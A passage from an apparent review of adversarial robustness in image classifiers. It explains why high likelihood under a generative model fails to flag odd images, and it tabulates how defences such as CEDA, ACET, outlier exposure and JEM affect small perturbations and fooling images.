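A check on $p(x)$ can also fail because generative models sometimes assign high likelihoods to images unlike their training data, as Nalisnick and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues found. Hein and colleagues cite this work and chose to train for low confidence partly for this reason.

High dimension makes such results less strange. Suppose a model describes images as 1,000 values that vary independently around grey, each with a standard deviation of 1. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

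$$-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{1000}x_i^2.$$

A typical image from this model scores about −500, because the squares average 1. A perfectly blank grey image scores 0, so its likelihood is $e^{500}$ times higher, although the model would almost never produce it. A rule that discounts only low-likelihood images would not discount the blank one. This matters for Nguyen's proposal because nearly blank canvases are among the easiest fooling images to make.

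### Measured effects on each failure

In the table, an arrow leads from the ordinary or unmodified network to the changed one. All ranking scores are for uniform noise.

| Intervention | Small perturbations | Fooling images |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No label changes | Confidence falls on noise and real images alike |
| CEDA, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy not measured; confidence stays at 100.0% | Confidence on plain noise 82.5% → 10.0%, on optimized noise 100.0% → 98.5% |
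| ACET with noise, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy not measured; confidence 100.0% → 63.3% | Confidence on optimized noise 100.0% → 11.2% |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy stays at 0.0% | Ranking score on optimized noise 9.4% → 43.1% |
| ACET with pictures, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy 0.0% → 52.3% | Ranking score on optimized noise 9.4% → 99.9% |
| ACET with pictures, Restricted ImageNet | Robust accuracy 0.0% → 6.2% | Ranking score on optimized noise 0.0% → 100.0% |
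| RATIO, budget 0.25, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy 0.0% → 70.5% | Ranking score on optimized noise 9.4% → 99.8% |
| Dense associative memory, $n=30$, MNIST | Accuracy at a fixed budget not measured; boundary images blend two digits | Search from noise draws digits; no success rate |
| Strong weight decay, MNIST | Not measured on the same network | Search from noise draws digits, at 35.2–52.2% confidence |
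| One-bit weights and activations, ImageNet | Error 97.9% → 96.8% | Not measured |
| MP-DBM, MNIST | Error of 97.5% | Not measured |
| JEM-0, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy 0.0% → 40.5% | Ranking score on plain noise 95.0% → 11.8%, on optimized noise 9.4% → 2.5% |
| Analysis by synthesis, MNIST | Robust accuracy at L2 1.5, 8% → 80% | No high confidence far from the data in the examples; no success rate |
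| Diffusion classifiers | Robustness reported | No measurement cited |
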